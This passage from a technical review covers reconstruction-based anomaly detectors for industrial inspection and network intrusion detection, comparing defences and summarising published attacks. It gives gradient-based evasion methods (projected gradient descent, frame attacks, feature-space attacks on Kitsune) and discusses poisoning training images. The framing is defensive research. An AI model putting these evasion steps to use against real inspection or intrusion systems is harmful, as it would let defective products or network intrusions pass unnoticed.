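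The failures on digits and jets were also of the weaker kind. The two-unit digit network of Bouman and Heskes could not copy every image, but it reconstructed some that resembled none of its training digits. The jet autoencoder had ten units before its bottleneck, so bottlenecks of four, three and two units met even the stricter-looking condition d < D/2, yet its AUC still fell to about 0.5. Its AUC also rose and then fell during training, as You and colleagues saw. A falling AUC with a shrinking error is therefore not enough to show that a network has learned an identity mapping.

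Cai and colleagues treat an abnormal scan as a healthy scan plus a lesion. In their analysis, an ideal code holds all the information in the healthy part and none about the lesion, but ordinary training enforces only the first requirement. They therefore recommend reducing the entropy of the codes, a measure of how much information they carry, until it matches the entropy of the normal data, most simply by narrowing the bottleneck. The table shows the image AUC they obtained on two sets of chest X-rays and two of brain scans.

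| Latent dimension | 128 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (RSNA) | 60.5 | 60.7 | 62.8 | 67.5 | 69.4 | 72.9 | 67.5 | 66.5 |
| Chest X-rays (VinDr-CXR) | 48.6 | 49.0 | 52.5 | 56.4 | 57.4 | 61.3 | 60.5 | 59.4 |
| Brain scans (Brain Tumor) | 86.5 | 86.8 | 87.1 | 85.9 | 84.1 | 70.8 | 47.3 | 36.6 |
| Brain scans (BraTS2021) | 80.5 | 81.3 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 81.0 | 79.4 | 77.2 | 72.8 |

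On the RSNA images, D/2 was 512, so none of the widths in that row allows a full copy. The AUC still varied by 12 points, so something other than the identity mapping was limiting detection. Bottlenecks wider than 512 did not produce a full copy either. The reconstruction error stopped shrinking, and abnormal images still had larger errors than normal ones.

Narrowing the bottleneck clearly helped on chest X-rays, but the best width depended on the data. Four units were best for both sets of X-rays and lowered the score on the Brain Tumor scans by 16 points. Choosing the width by AUC requires abnormal images, which engineers may not have. Making the bottleneck no wider than the normal data requires doesn't control what the code of an anomaly contains. The two-unit plane network met this condition and still reproduced the mixture (3, 3, 0).

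### A bottleneck with noise

ShortcutBreaker combines a narrow bottleneck with noise. Its encoder is a large transformer pretrained on photographs and then frozen, and a smaller trainable part rebuilds the encoder's features. The bottleneck cuts the number of features at each position by a factor of four, then restores it. During training, the restoring step also randomly sets 40 percent of the values to zero. Tang and colleagues place one such bottleneck before each half of the decoder. They suspect that noise alone works poorly on varied data because a network that has seen many visual patterns learns to undo the noise.

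The decoder also replaces attention with a fixed filter. Attention weights depend on the input, so a position with an unfamiliar defect can put nearly all its weight on itself and pass the defect through. The filter applies the same weights, learned during training, to every image. It works on the image's spatial frequencies, which is equivalent to combining each position with all the others using the same pattern of weights. Tang and colleagues set each position's weight on itself to zero and randomly remove some of the other weights during training.

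| Version | Image AUC, MVTec AD | Image AUC, Real-IAD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention, no low-rank bottleneck | 98.6 | 84.7 |
| Low-rank noisy bottleneck | 99.7 | 88.7 |
| Fixed filter with masking | 99.1 | 85.3 |
| Both | 99.8 | 90.8 |

The bottleneck contributed more than the filter on both benchmarks. Tang and colleagues also examined the anomaly scores on Real-IAD. Without a bottleneck, the training error was close to zero, and the average score was 0.024 for good products and 0.029 for defective ones. The network was therefore reproducing nearly everything. With the low-rank bottleneck, scores rose a little on good products and much more on defective ones.

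### Synthetic defects that the network must repair

Another approach damages images of good products and trains the network to restore them. Astrid, Zaheer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Autoencoder's Weakness to Generate Pseudo Anomalies*, let a second network decide what the damage should be. This noise generator receives a normal input X and produces noise ΔX. Its loss is

(1/d) × (‖F(X + ΔX) − (X + ΔX)‖² − λ‖ΔX‖²)

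where F is the autoencoder, d is the number of values in the input and λ sets how strongly the loss rewards large noise. The generator does best when it adds a lot of noise that the autoencoder still reproduces. The two networks train in turn, and the autoencoder learns to return X when it receives X + ΔX. The generator thus looks for blind spots during training, much as the Markov chains do in the normalized autoencoder.

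In the example with two normal classes, the plane network reproduces (3, 3, 0), so the generator is rewarded for adding (0, 3, 0) to the normal point (3, 0, 0). The autoencoder then learns to undo that change. But adding (3, 0, 0) to (0, 3, 0) also gives (3, 3, 0), so the autoencoder has two conflicting targets. If the two occur equally often, its best output is their average, (1.5, 1.5, 0), and (3, 3, 0) gets an error of 1.5 instead of zero.

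Whether the generator properly searches for blind spots depends on λ. If the autoencoder removes the noise completely, the generator's loss is (1 − λ)‖ΔX‖²/d. With λ below 1 this is positive, so the generator gains nothing from noise that the autoencoder can already remove. With λ above 1, it gains from adding noise whether or not the autoencoder reproduces it. Astrid and colleagues used 0.1 for surveillance video and 10 for the CIFAR-10 photographs, so the generator properly searches for blind spots only in the video experiments. On each of three video datasets, the best of five runs gained about two points of AUC. On CIFAR-10 the AUC rose from 60.1 to 67.8, while the best setting of ordinary random noise gave 63.2.

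Wang and colleagues apply the repair idea to factory images with hand-designed synthetic defects, an approach they take from DRAEM, an earlier detector that covers parts of normal images with irregular patches of other textures. A frozen encoder computes the features of the clean image, and the decoder must produce those features from both the clean and the damaged version. If the features of a damaged image have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to those of the clean one (1 means they point in the same direction), a decoder that copies its input has a loss of 0.4 on that image, and one that repairs the damage has a loss of 0. Wang and colleagues also tried pushing the two sets of features apart in the damaged areas, but training the decoder to repair the damage worked better.

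They add random masking of the features and a second network, also trained on synthetic defects, that outlines the damaged area. For their test on Real-IAD, they started from Dinomaly, a 2025 detector by Guo and colleagues that uses dropout in its bottleneck.

| Version | Image AUC | Pixel AP |
|---|---|---|
| Dinomaly | 89.3 | 42.8 |
| With masking | 89.6 | 44.4 |
| With repair | 91.0 | 39.3 |
| With repair and masking | 91.0 | 37.1 |
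| With repair, masking and outlining | 91.3 | 54.0 |

Repair accounted for most of the gain in image AUC but made the location of defects less precise until Wang and colleagues added the outlining network. The method also has trouble with logical defects, such as a missing or misplaced component. On the transistors in MVTec AD, it usually recognized the defective images, but its AP for locating the fault was only about 50 percent. Every visible part of such a product may look normal, as in the digits made from the halves of two others, and training with textured patches doesn't expose the network to that kind of fault.

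### Prototypes and a bounded loss

*BoRAD* (Hoang, Nguyen and Huynh, 2026) presents a detector that addresses both copying and a second failure, in which a network rebuilds one product with the appearance of another. This second failure gives good products high anomaly scores. Compressing the code too much in an attempt to prevent copying can cause it, because different products then share the same code.

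BoRAD learns a set of prototype vectors that it uses only during training. It makes two versions of each image's features, masking different parts of each in about half of the training steps. It then computes v = (f Pᵀ)P for each version, where f is a feature vector and the rows of P are prototypes. This has the same form as the PCA reconstruction, so v lies in the subspace that the prototypes span. One loss makes the two versions agree at each position, which is meant to remove details that don't belong to normal products. Another compares whole images relative to the prototypes, to keep different products apart.

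The full version had an image AUC of 99.08 on MVTec AD, compared with 98.16 for the plain network. Removing any one of its four components lowered the score by at most 0.24 points, and removing the position-by-position loss, which is meant to prevent copying, lowered it by 0.16. The components help together, but the test can't establish which of them matters because the score varied by 0.13 between runs. Hoang and colleagues expect the method to be weaker on subtle defects that lie close to the subspace of normal features.

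Nguyen, Hoang and Huynh (2026), in *Statistical Non-linear Reconstruction Loss for Image Anomaly Detection*, change the loss instead. Most features from the frozen encoder are close to zero, but a few are very large. Squared error gives large errors the most weight, so training works hard to reproduce these extremes, and Nguyen and colleagues think the network learns to copy as a result. They pass both the features F and the reconstruction F̂ through a sigmoid function σ, which maps any number to between 0 and 1:

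loss = ‖σ(kF) − σ(kF̂)‖²

The factor k is 8 divided by the width of the range that contains most of the normal features. If that range runs from −8 to 8, k is 0.5. Rebuilding a feature of 2 as 1 then gives a loss of 0.012, while rebuilding 20 as 12 gives about 0.000006. With squared error, the losses would be 1 and 64.

Training therefore does little to make the network reproduce extreme values accurately. The training images show only good products, so these values are extremes of normal appearance, although Nguyen and colleagues describe them as potential anomalies. The same function produces the anomaly score. A defect with a feature of 20 scores close to 0 if the network rebuilds it as 12, and about 0.25 if the network rebuilds it as 0. The detector works only if the network brings extreme features most of the way back to normal.

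The new loss raised the image AUC on MVTec AD from 97.9 to 99.0 and on VisA from 94.4 to 95.3. The choice of range changed the MVTec AD result by only about 0.2 points.

### Whether copying has stopped

| Detector | MVTec AD | VisA | Real-IAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 96.5 | 88.8 | 83.0 |
| Dinomaly | 99.6 | 98.7 | 89.3 |
| ShortcutBreaker | 99.8 | 98.7 | 90.8 |
| Collaborative Reconstruction and Repair | 99.7 | 99.2 | 91.3 |
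| BoRAD | 99.1 | 95.5 | 87.4 |
| Non-linear loss | 99.0 | 95.3 | – |

These image AUCs have improved greatly since 2022, but the networks may still copy defects, since an AUC depends only on the order of the scores. On Real-IAD, the unprotected network of Tang and colleagues reproduced nearly everything, with average scores of 0.024 and 0.029, and still ranked 84.7 percent of pairs of good and defective products correctly. A network can copy a defect almost perfectly and still detect it, as long as it copies good products slightly better.

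Part of the improvement probably comes from other changes. The unprotected version of ShortcutBreaker scored 98.6 on MVTec AD, two points more than UniAD with all three of its protections. It uses a different encoder and larger images than the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues. Their starting point, a plain transformer with added noise and the same kind of encoder as UniAD, scored 97.9. These starting points leave little room for improvement on MVTec AD, so a gain of a few tenths there is weak evidence about copying.

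Detectors make more errors on harder data. The best detector in the table scored 91.3 on Real-IAD, which means it misranks about one pair in eleven. Wang and colleagues also tested their detector on HSS-IAD, a collection of real industrial parts including magnetic tiles, sheet steel and engine castings, where surface marks from normal machining resemble defects. It scored 80.4, against 77.7 for Dinomaly. A detector with a high average can also do poorly on individual products. The detector with the non-linear loss has a mean of 95.3 on VisA but scored 85.4 on one of the two macaroni types.

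Hoang and colleagues measured copying more directly on MVTec AD by calculating the cosine similarity between the encoder's features and the reconstruction. Across the four versions they compared, the similarity fell from 0.914 to 0.887 at positions inside real defects and from 0.959 to 0.951 at normal positions. The best version still reproduced the features of defects quite closely, and the gap between defective and normal positions grew only from 0.045 to 0.064.

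Even this measure needs a baseline. A scratched screw looks mostly like an undamaged one, so a network that repaired the scratch perfectly would also produce features similar to those of the damaged image. Interpreting 0.887 requires knowing how similar the damaged image's features are to those of the same screw without the scratch. Such image pairs are rare for real defects but always available for synthetic ones, so a test on synthetic defects could measure whether each reconstruction is closer to the clean image or the damaged one.

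## Attacks on image novelty and inspection detectors

Natural misses happen when an anomaly has low reconstruction error by chance. An attacker with a copy of the detector can instead start from a particular anomaly, such as a photograph of a cracked bottle, and search for a nearly identical image that the network reconstructs well.

### Following the gradient of the score

Let x be the anomalous image, a list of n pixel values between 0 and 1, and let A(x) be its reconstruction. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves

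minimize (1/n) × ‖(x + δ) − A(x + δ)‖², subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

The limit ε keeps the altered image looking like the original. The attack succeeds if the reconstruction error drops below the threshold. The formula compares the altered image with its own reconstruction because the detector never receives the original.

To find out which way to change each pixel, write r = x − A(x), so that the error is E(x) = (1/n) × (r₁² + … + rₙ²). Increasing pixel j by a tiny amount h changes the image by h at that position. It also changes the reconstruction at every position i by Jᵢⱼh, where Jᵢⱼ is the derivative of output i with respect to input j. The chain rule then gives

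∂E/∂xⱼ = (2/n) × (rⱼ − Σᵢ Jᵢⱼrᵢ)

Stepping against the first term moves each pixel towards its reconstructed value. The second term accounts for how the reconstruction changes with the input. In a fully trained linear autoencoder the second term is zero, because r is perpendicular to the subspace of possible outputs, so the gradient points directly away from that subspace. For the two-thermometer detector at (1, −1), the gradient is (1, −1), so the attacker should lower the first reading and raise the second. An attacker who controls both sensors needs to change each by 0.78, half the change needed with one sensor.

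An image has far more numbers over which to spread the change. The standard method, projected gradient descent, repeats the step

x ← x − α × sign(∇E(x))

and after each step moves any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit. Taking only the sign makes every pixel move by the full α, however small its own effect. In a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, suppose each value has a slope of 0.0005. Changing one value by 0.01 lowers the error by 0.000005, and changing all of them lowers it by about 0.015.

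The attacker can compute this gradient with the same software that trained the network, holding the weights fixed and adjusting the pixels. The attack needs no labels and directly lowers the detector's own score. Training a normalized autoencoder uses almost the same steps, plus noise, to find negative samples. The attack can still fail, because the search can get stuck or there may be no image with a low error within ε of the anomaly.

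Adding the step instead of subtracting it raises the error, so the same method can make a normal image trigger a false alarm. An attacker would do this to stop a production line or teach its operators to ignore alarms, and would lower the error of an anomaly to get a defective part through inspection.

### Attacks on autoencoders trained on one class

In *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, Lo, Oza and Patel (2021) attacked the test images by raising the error of every normal image and lowering the error of every anomaly, then measured the AUC. They use "novelty detection" to mean anomaly detection in which the anomalies belong to classes absent from the training data.

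They used five datasets. For MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) and CIFAR-10, they trained a separate autoencoder on each class and drew anomalies equally from the other nine. They also trained one network for each of the 15 products in MVTec AD, the inspection benchmark, and one on ShanghaiTech, which contains surveillance video from 13 scenes. They shrank all images to 32 × 32 pixels, which can erase a thin scratch from an inspection photograph. The code in their network had more numbers than the image had pixels, so the code's size did little to stop the network from copying its input.

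The table gives the AUC of the undefended autoencoder. The frame attack changes only the outermost ring of pixels, 124 of the 1,024. Each of these pixels may change by 10 times as much as in the whole-image attack for photographs and inspection images, and by 6 to 8 times as much for digits and clothing. In the black-box attack, Lo and colleagues computed the changes on a different autoencoder and applied them to this one.

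| Dataset | Pixel limit, whole-image attack | No attack | Whole image | Frame | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25/255 | 0.964 | 0.051 | 0.014 | 0.790 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 16/255 | 0.892 | 0.088 | 0.112 | 0.562 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.550 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.227 |
| MVTec AD | 2/255 | 0.667 | 0.032 | 0.061 | 0.595 |
| ShanghaiTech | 8/255 | 0.523 | 0.034 | 0.000 | 0.220 |

AUCs this far below 0.5 mean that the attack reversed the difference between the two kinds of image rather than just hiding it. On digits, the frame attack did more damage than the whole-image attack, even though it left the digit itself unchanged.

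For inspection images, a change of two grey levels out of 255 brought the AUC to 0.000 on at least ten of the 15 products. However, the detector was weak even without an attack. It scored 0.320 on carpet and 0.332 on screws, and averaged 0.667, while current detectors reach 0.99 or more on full-size images. These results show that a reconstruction score on inspection images is easy to manipulate, but they do not show how much a strong detector's AUC would drop. The black-box attack, which is closer to what an outsider could do, lowered the average only to 0.595.

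### Missed anomalies and false alarms

Attacking both sides at once does not show which of the two failures is responsible. Lo and colleagues also attacked each side alone on three of the datasets, again with the undefended autoencoder.

| Dataset | No attack | Only normal images attacked | Only anomalies attacked | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.964 | 0.167 | 0.939 | 0.051 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.892 | 0.284 | 0.788 | 0.088 |
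| CIFAR-10 | 0.550 | 0.111 | 0.332 | 0.034 |

Most of the damage comes from false alarms. An attacker who only disguises anomalies lowers the AUC by a negligible 0.025 on digits. The loss is 0.104 on clothing and 0.218 on photographs, where the detector was already close to guessing.

One likely reason is that reconstruction error has no upper limit but cannot fall below zero, and a small change can make an unstable network produce nonsense. Example reconstructions under a strong frame attack fit this explanation. The undefended network still captured the shape of the anomalous digits, which a low error requires, but its reconstructions of normal digits were no longer recognizable.

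The inspection images have no such breakdown, so the fall from 0.667 to 0.032 does not show how often a disguised defect would pass.

### What adversarial training recovers

Adversarial training is the usual defence in image classification. At each training step, the engineer attacks the training images and trains the network on the altered versions. With w for the weights, the problem becomes

minimize over w the average, over normal images x, of max E(x + δ) with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

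Only normal images are available for adversarial training, so the network is trained to resist false alarms but never trained on disguised anomalies. On digits, adversarial training raised the AUC from 0.051 to 0.357 when both normal images and anomalies were attacked, and from 0.167 to 0.745 when only normal images were attacked. When only anomalies were attacked, the AUC fell from 0.939 to 0.753. Lo and colleagues say that the defended networks overfit the altered normal images. The objective may also contribute, since it trains the network to reproduce the altered image, including the changes, which widens the region of low error around the normal data. A denoising autoencoder is instead trained to return the clean image.

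Ordinary adversarial training did almost nothing for the inspection images, where the AUC went from 0.032 to 0.053.

### PrincipaLS

Lo and colleagues' own defence, PrincipaLS (principal latent space), discards most of the code in two steps, both using principal component analysis. It does this because a detector for one class needs to keep only what describes that class, unlike a classifier, which has to keep enough information to tell many classes apart.

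The encoder turns the image into a grid of positions, each holding a long vector, and a sigmoid keeps every value between 0 and 1. The first step replaces the vector at each position with the average vector plus a multiple of one fixed direction, so a single number, the multiple, now describes each position. For example, if the average is (0.5, 0.5), the fixed direction is (0.6, 0.8) and an attack has pushed a vector to (0.9, 0.4), the vector differs from the average by (0.4, −0.1). The component of that difference along the fixed direction is 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.16. The vector becomes (0.5, 0.5) + 0.16 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.596, 0.628), which removes the rest of the attacker's change.

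The second step treats the grid of these numbers as one vector and keeps only its components along eight patterns. Reversing the two steps gives the decoder a code of the original size with only eight degrees of freedom. During training, the network learns the averages, the direction and the patterns from normal images, using a running average over batches, and they stay fixed afterwards. An attacker can therefore change the eight components but not the patterns, so the reconstruction of an anomaly should look like a normal image and have a large error.

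The table shows the AUC with both sides attacked. PrincipaLS includes adversarial training.

| Dataset | Undefended | Adversarial training | PrincipaLS | PrincipaLS, frame attack | PrincipaLS, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.051 | 0.357 | 0.706 | 0.636 | 0.973 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.088 | 0.368 | 0.613 | 0.605 | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.034 | 0.145 | 0.246 | 0.244 | 0.577 |
| MVTec AD | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.243 | 0.164 | 0.638 |
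| ShanghaiTech | 0.034 | 0.168 | 0.223 | 0.051 | 0.498 |

It is the best defence in most of these comparisons, but the attack still reverses the ranking on all but the two simplest datasets. Even on digits, the AUC overstates the detector's performance. At a threshold that catches 95 percent of the anomalies, the detector flagged 17 percent of normal digits without an attack and 80 percent with one.

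Much of the improvement on digits comes from limiting how much information the code can hold. The AUC under attack was 0.566 with the first step alone and 0.706 with both steps. Keeping 64 directions instead of one lowered it from 0.706 to 0.557, while the AUC without an attack barely changed. Cutting the eight patterns to one also lowered the AUC under attack, to 0.549, because the code then lost information about the normal class.

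With the two sides attacked separately, the defended networks scored as follows.

| Defence | Attacked side | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Normal images | 0.745 | 0.656 | 0.309 |
| Adversarial training | Anomalies | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.328 |
| PrincipaLS | Normal images | 0.905 | 0.786 | 0.399 |
| PrincipaLS | Anomalies | 0.881 | 0.781 | 0.407 |

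PrincipaLS greatly improves protection against false alarms on all three datasets. Against disguised anomalies, it does worse than no defence on digits (0.881 compared with 0.939), about the same on clothing, and better only on photographs.

Lo and colleagues tested two attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. One tried to find images whose code the two steps would leave unchanged, and the other tried to push the reduced code as far as possible from that of the original image. Neither beat the ordinary attack, which is useful evidence for the defence, though a different attack might still work. The defence was weaker when there was more than one normal class, as on a factory line with many products. With 0 and 2 as the normal digits, the AUC under attack was 0.412, compared with 0.051 without a defence.

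### Projecting onto the network's range, and stabilizing the code

Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2020) studied only evasion in *Robustness of Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Under Adversarial Impact*. They used sensor readings from a cyber-physical testbed, treated periods of deliberate physical attack as the anomalies, and assumed an adversary who adjusts the readings to make them look normal. Their autoencoder was vulnerable, particularly to the gradient attack.

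Their defence, the Approximate Projection Autoencoder (APAE), tries to return the point in the decoder's range nearest to the input. If a network always did this, an attacker who moved the input by a distance of 1 could lower its reconstruction error by at most 1, because the distance from an input to a fixed set cannot shrink by more than the input moves. Ordinary autoencoders do not return the nearest point, and their outputs can jump after a small change to the input, so an attacker may be able to lower the error by more. APAE starts from the encoder's code and adjusts it by gradient descent to bring the decoded output as close to the input as it can. It also divides each feature's error by that feature's typical error, so that sensors the network always reconstructs badly do not dominate the score.

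The guarantee would be exact only for a true projection, and it can be too weak to be useful for images. Changing every pixel of a 1,024-pixel grey image by 25/255 moves the image a distance of 3.1. An anomaly with a summed squared error of 9 is only 3 from the range, so the guarantee doesn't rule out a change of this size reducing its error to zero.

When Lo and colleagues tested APAE on digits, attacking both normal and anomalous images, it scored 0.104, compared with 0.357 for ordinary adversarial training. APAE also reduced detection speed by 78 percent, while PrincipaLS reduced it by 13 percent. This test puts APAE at a disadvantage, since Goodge and colleagues designed it to defend against disguised anomalies and most of the damage here comes from false alarms. Lo and colleagues did not include APAE when they tested attacks on normal and anomalous images separately.

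In 2021, Salehi and colleagues proposed ARAE, an adversarially trained autoencoder. For each normal training image, they search for a small change that alters its code as much as possible, then train the network to keep the code nearly the same despite that change. They mainly wanted to improve detection, reasoning that a network whose code is stable under small changes has to learn more meaningful features. ARAE is a weak defence against attacks on the score. In tests by Lo and colleagues, its AUC on digits was 0.965 without an attack and 0.133 with one, compared with 0.051 for the plain autoencoder under attack. Attacking the code is also much less effective than attacking the score. It lowered the undefended network's AUC on digits only to 0.773, so training against it does little to prepare a network for the stronger attack.

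Bouman and Heskes object that ARAE does not make an autoencoder reliable even without an attacker, because well-reconstructed anomalies often have nearly normal codes. They infer this from experiments with ordinary autoencoders, and they doubt code-based scores for the same reason. The earlier example of a network that reproduces a whole plane supports their objection. Its encoder drops the third coordinate, so a small change to the input never moves the code by more than the input moved. The code therefore has the stability that ARAE is meant to produce, yet the network still reproduces the anomalies (3, 3, 0) and (300, 0, 0) perfectly.

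Close codes cannot fully explain why an anomaly is reconstructed well. If an anomaly has almost the same code as a normal image, a smooth decoder turns both into almost the same picture, so an anomaly that looks different from it gets a large error. Anomalies can be missed where the decoder changes quickly or where the code lies between two normal classes, as with the image that mixed a 0 and a 1. ARAE trains the network only within a small distance of each normal image, and such anomalies can lie farther away.

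### Recent tests on inspection detectors

*Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) uses reconstruction error as the anomaly score. It builds a common attack for several kinds of inspection detector and proposes a defended detector called AdvRAD. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images step by step, and in classification engineers use it to clean an attacked image before the classifier sees it. Cleaning the image first is risky for inspection because restoring it to normal may also remove the defect. AdvRAD uses one diffusion model as both cleaner and detector, so removing a defect helps detection by making the output differ from the input.

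Work from 2025 has moved towards other designs. *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025) uses contrastive learning, which trains a network by comparing pairs of images instead of reconstructing them. *PatchGuard* (2025) trains a vision transformer with synthetic anomalies because ordinary adversarial training would use only normal images.

*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) gives results for a detector that learns each MVTec AD product from only a few images. Detectors of this kind usually measure how far each patch lies from stored normal patches, so the results bear on inspection in general more than on reconstruction. With eight images per product, the image AUCs, as percentages, include these:

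| Product | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Leather | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Bottle | 100.0 | 97.8 |
| Cable | 95.9 | 76.2 |
| Metal nut | 100.0 | 71.3 |
| Pill | 97.9 | 58.4 |
| Hazelnut | 99.8 | 54.0 |

Near-perfect results without an attack are a poor guide to results under attack. Leather and hazelnut have almost the same score in the first column but differ by 46 points in the second, and the hazelnut figure also varies by about 17 points between runs.

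The two-sided attack is common in this field, and *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs* uses it too. A low AUC under this attack may come mostly from false alarms, as it did on digits. Inspection detectors may be especially prone to this because they usually score an image by the highest value in its anomaly map. An attacker can cause a false alarm by raising one patch's score above the threshold, but has to lower the score of every patch a defect affects to hide it.

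### Who could attack an inspection line

The experiments that limit pixel change assume an attacker who can alter the image between the camera and the detector. In a factory, this could be an employee, a contractor who maintains the inspection software, or an intruder on the plant's network. The gradient attack also requires the detector's weights or a good substitute for them.

An attacker with this much access usually has easier options. They could raise the threshold, change the recorded verdict, or replace the photograph of a defective part with an old photograph of a good one. The old photograph has a low error without any optimization. A small, invisible change is useful only if someone also looks at the images or other software checks them for duplicates. The pixel limit ε therefore represents a human inspector or a second check, which many plants may not have.

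A supplier who wants defective parts to pass is a more plausible attacker, with access to the parts but usually not to the images or the weights. The supplier has to change the part itself, and the change must work under different lighting and positions and leave the part looking acceptable to the customer. Polishing or painting over a scratch would do this without any knowledge of the detector. If the detector then passes the part, its score is correct for the image, and only another kind of measurement could find the fault.

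The frame attack comes closest to a physical attack, since somebody could in principle print a pattern on the tray or fixture around a part. Lo and colleagues class it as physically realizable, but they applied it to digital images and computed a new frame for each one. A printed frame would have to work for every part that passes and through a real camera. It is also easy to defeat on a production line, because the engineer knows where the part will be and can crop the image or mask everything around the part.

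Causing false alarms takes less effort than disguising a defect. An attacker who can reach the production line could smear the camera lens or dim a lamp without computing any gradients. The interruption would be expensive, but people would notice it, whereas a disguised defect might go unnoticed until the product fails.

An attacker with access to the training images could compromise the detector less conspicuously. A supplier who provides the "good" samples for a new product could poison them by including parts with the defect it expects to ship. None of the defences above addresses this, because they all depend on clean training data.

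The results in this section come from tests on public datasets and a testbed, so they measure what an attacker with a given level of access could achieve, not how often anyone tries. A plant's first precaution is to control who can write to the image store, the weights and the threshold. An attacker who cannot reach any of these has to alter the product or its surroundings, where the per-pixel calculations above are much harder to apply.

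## Attacks on autoencoder-based network intrusion detectors

A network intrusion detection system monitors packets, the small units in which computers exchange data, and converts them into numbers before any neural network processes them. Older systems compare traffic with a list of known attacks and miss anything that isn't on the list. Autoencoders trained on ordinary traffic can in principle catch new attacks as well. An intruder usually can't reach the detection software and controls only the traffic that their own machines send, so they have to alter that traffic to avoid detection.

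### How Kitsune scores a packet

*Kitsune* (Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues, 2018) presented an autoencoder detector small enough to run on a router, and several later studies attacked it. For every packet, Kitsune computes 115 statistics about recent traffic from the sender and between the sender and the receiver. These consist of 23 quantities describing packet sizes, packet counts, the gaps between packets, and how traffic in one direction relates to traffic in the other, each calculated over five time spans from a tenth of a second to a minute.

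Kitsune does not store old packets. It keeps running totals, and when a new packet arrives it first multiplies them by

2^(−λt)

where t is the number of seconds since the last packet and λ sets how fast the past fades. Suppose a connection's running count is 10 and its running total of packet sizes is 1,000 bytes, so the mean size is 100 bytes. One second later, a packet of 1,000 bytes arrives. With λ = 1, the old totals halve to 5 and 500, and the new packet brings them to 6 and 1,500, a mean of 250. With λ = 0.01, the old totals barely fade, and the mean rises to about 182. The same packet also changes the count, the spread of sizes and the gap statistics over all five time spans.

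Next, Kitsune groups statistics that rise and fall together in ordinary traffic, capping the size of each group. A small autoencoder for each group learns how its statistics normally relate, as the two-thermometer detector did. The errors of these small autoencoders are the inputs to an output autoencoder, which learns their usual pattern. If two of these errors always rose together during training, a packet that raises only one of them gets a high final score. The final score is the square root of the output autoencoder's mean squared error, so it ranks packets in the same order as the mean squared error.

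Kitsune scales every statistic so that its training range runs from 0 to 1, and its sigmoid units cannot output more than 1. A statistic at five times its training maximum therefore leaves a gap of at least 4 between input and reconstruction, whatever the weights. Traffic far outside the normal range scores very high, whereas a linear autoencoder can reconstruct some arbitrarily large inputs with zero error.

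The small autoencoders are less strict about values inside the normal range. Their hidden layers are three quarters as wide as their inputs, so a group of ten statistics passes through eight units. Mirsky and colleagues also tested groups of one, which involve no compression. They still recommend very small groups, or a single large one, to users who care more about detection than speed. This suggests that much of Kitsune's detection comes from statistics that leave their usual range.

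Kitsune assumes that all traffic during training is harmless, and by default sets its threshold to the largest training score multiplied by a constant of at least 1. Mirsky and colleagues call this the naive approach and suggest fitting a distribution to the training scores instead. A single odd packet during training can permanently raise the threshold. In their basic procedure, the detector also scores each packet before learning from it, so the maximum may come from the first few packets, when the weights are still nearly random. Mirsky and colleagues acknowledge that an intruder who is already on the network during training may escape detection afterwards. They propose skipping any training packet with a high score, or running a signature-based system alongside Kitsune.

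### How much Kitsune detects without an evader

Mirsky and colleagues tested Kitsune against nine attacks on a network of eight surveillance cameras and a second network of household devices. It performed nearly as well as detectors that could store the whole training set and go over it repeatedly. With 35 small autoencoders, it processed about 5,400 packets a second on one core of a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer.

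Hashemi and Keller (2020), *Enhancing Robustness Against Adversarial Examples in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, got much worse results with Kitsune's autoencoders on CICIDS2017, a public recording of one working week on a test network with a dozen kinds of attack. They set the threshold so that 1 percent of harmless packets raised an alarm. The autoencoders caught an average of 5.71 percent of malicious packets across the attack types, and the detection rate exceeded the false-alarm rate for only one of the eleven types tested. Hashemi and Keller attribute these results to natural outlier reconstruction, which they call over-generalization.

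The recordings may explain part of the difference. A few cameras sending steady video are easier to model than a varied office network, and Kitsune learns from each packet only once. The false-alarm rate matters as well. The CICIDS2017 test days contain about 40 million harmless packets, so a 1 percent rate means about 400,000 false alarms in four days. Several of the attack studies use a 10 percent rate, which would mean about 4 million.

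### Changing the statistics directly

Clements, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Rallying Adversarial Techniques against Deep Learning for Network Security*, ran feature-space attacks on Kitsune's neural networks. They rebuilt the networks in software that can calculate gradients, assumed that the attacker knew all the weights, and changed the scaled statistics directly. The attacks followed the gradient of the score, as the attacks on image detectors do, but differed in which changes they kept small:

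- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every statistic by the same amount in a single step.
- The saliency-map attack (JSMA) changes one statistic at a time, always the one with the most effect.
- The Carlini–Wagner attack searches repeatedly for a change with a small Euclidean length.
- The elastic-net attack also penalizes the sum of the absolute changes, which leaves most statistics untouched.

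Clements and colleagues ran each attack on 1,000 inputs for each of two goals. Their labels for the goals do not match their description of the inputs. They define a hiding attack as one that makes malicious traffic look harmless, but say their hiding attacks started from harmless inputs. The table therefore gives both the label and the likely starting input.

| Method | Success, labelled "hiding" (harmless inputs) | Statistics changed | Success, labelled "false alarm" (inputs near the threshold, apparently malicious) | Statistics changed |
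|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 100 | 4% | 100 |
| JSMA | 100% | 2.33 | 0% | – |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| Elastic net | 100% | 1.21 | 100% | 8.74 |

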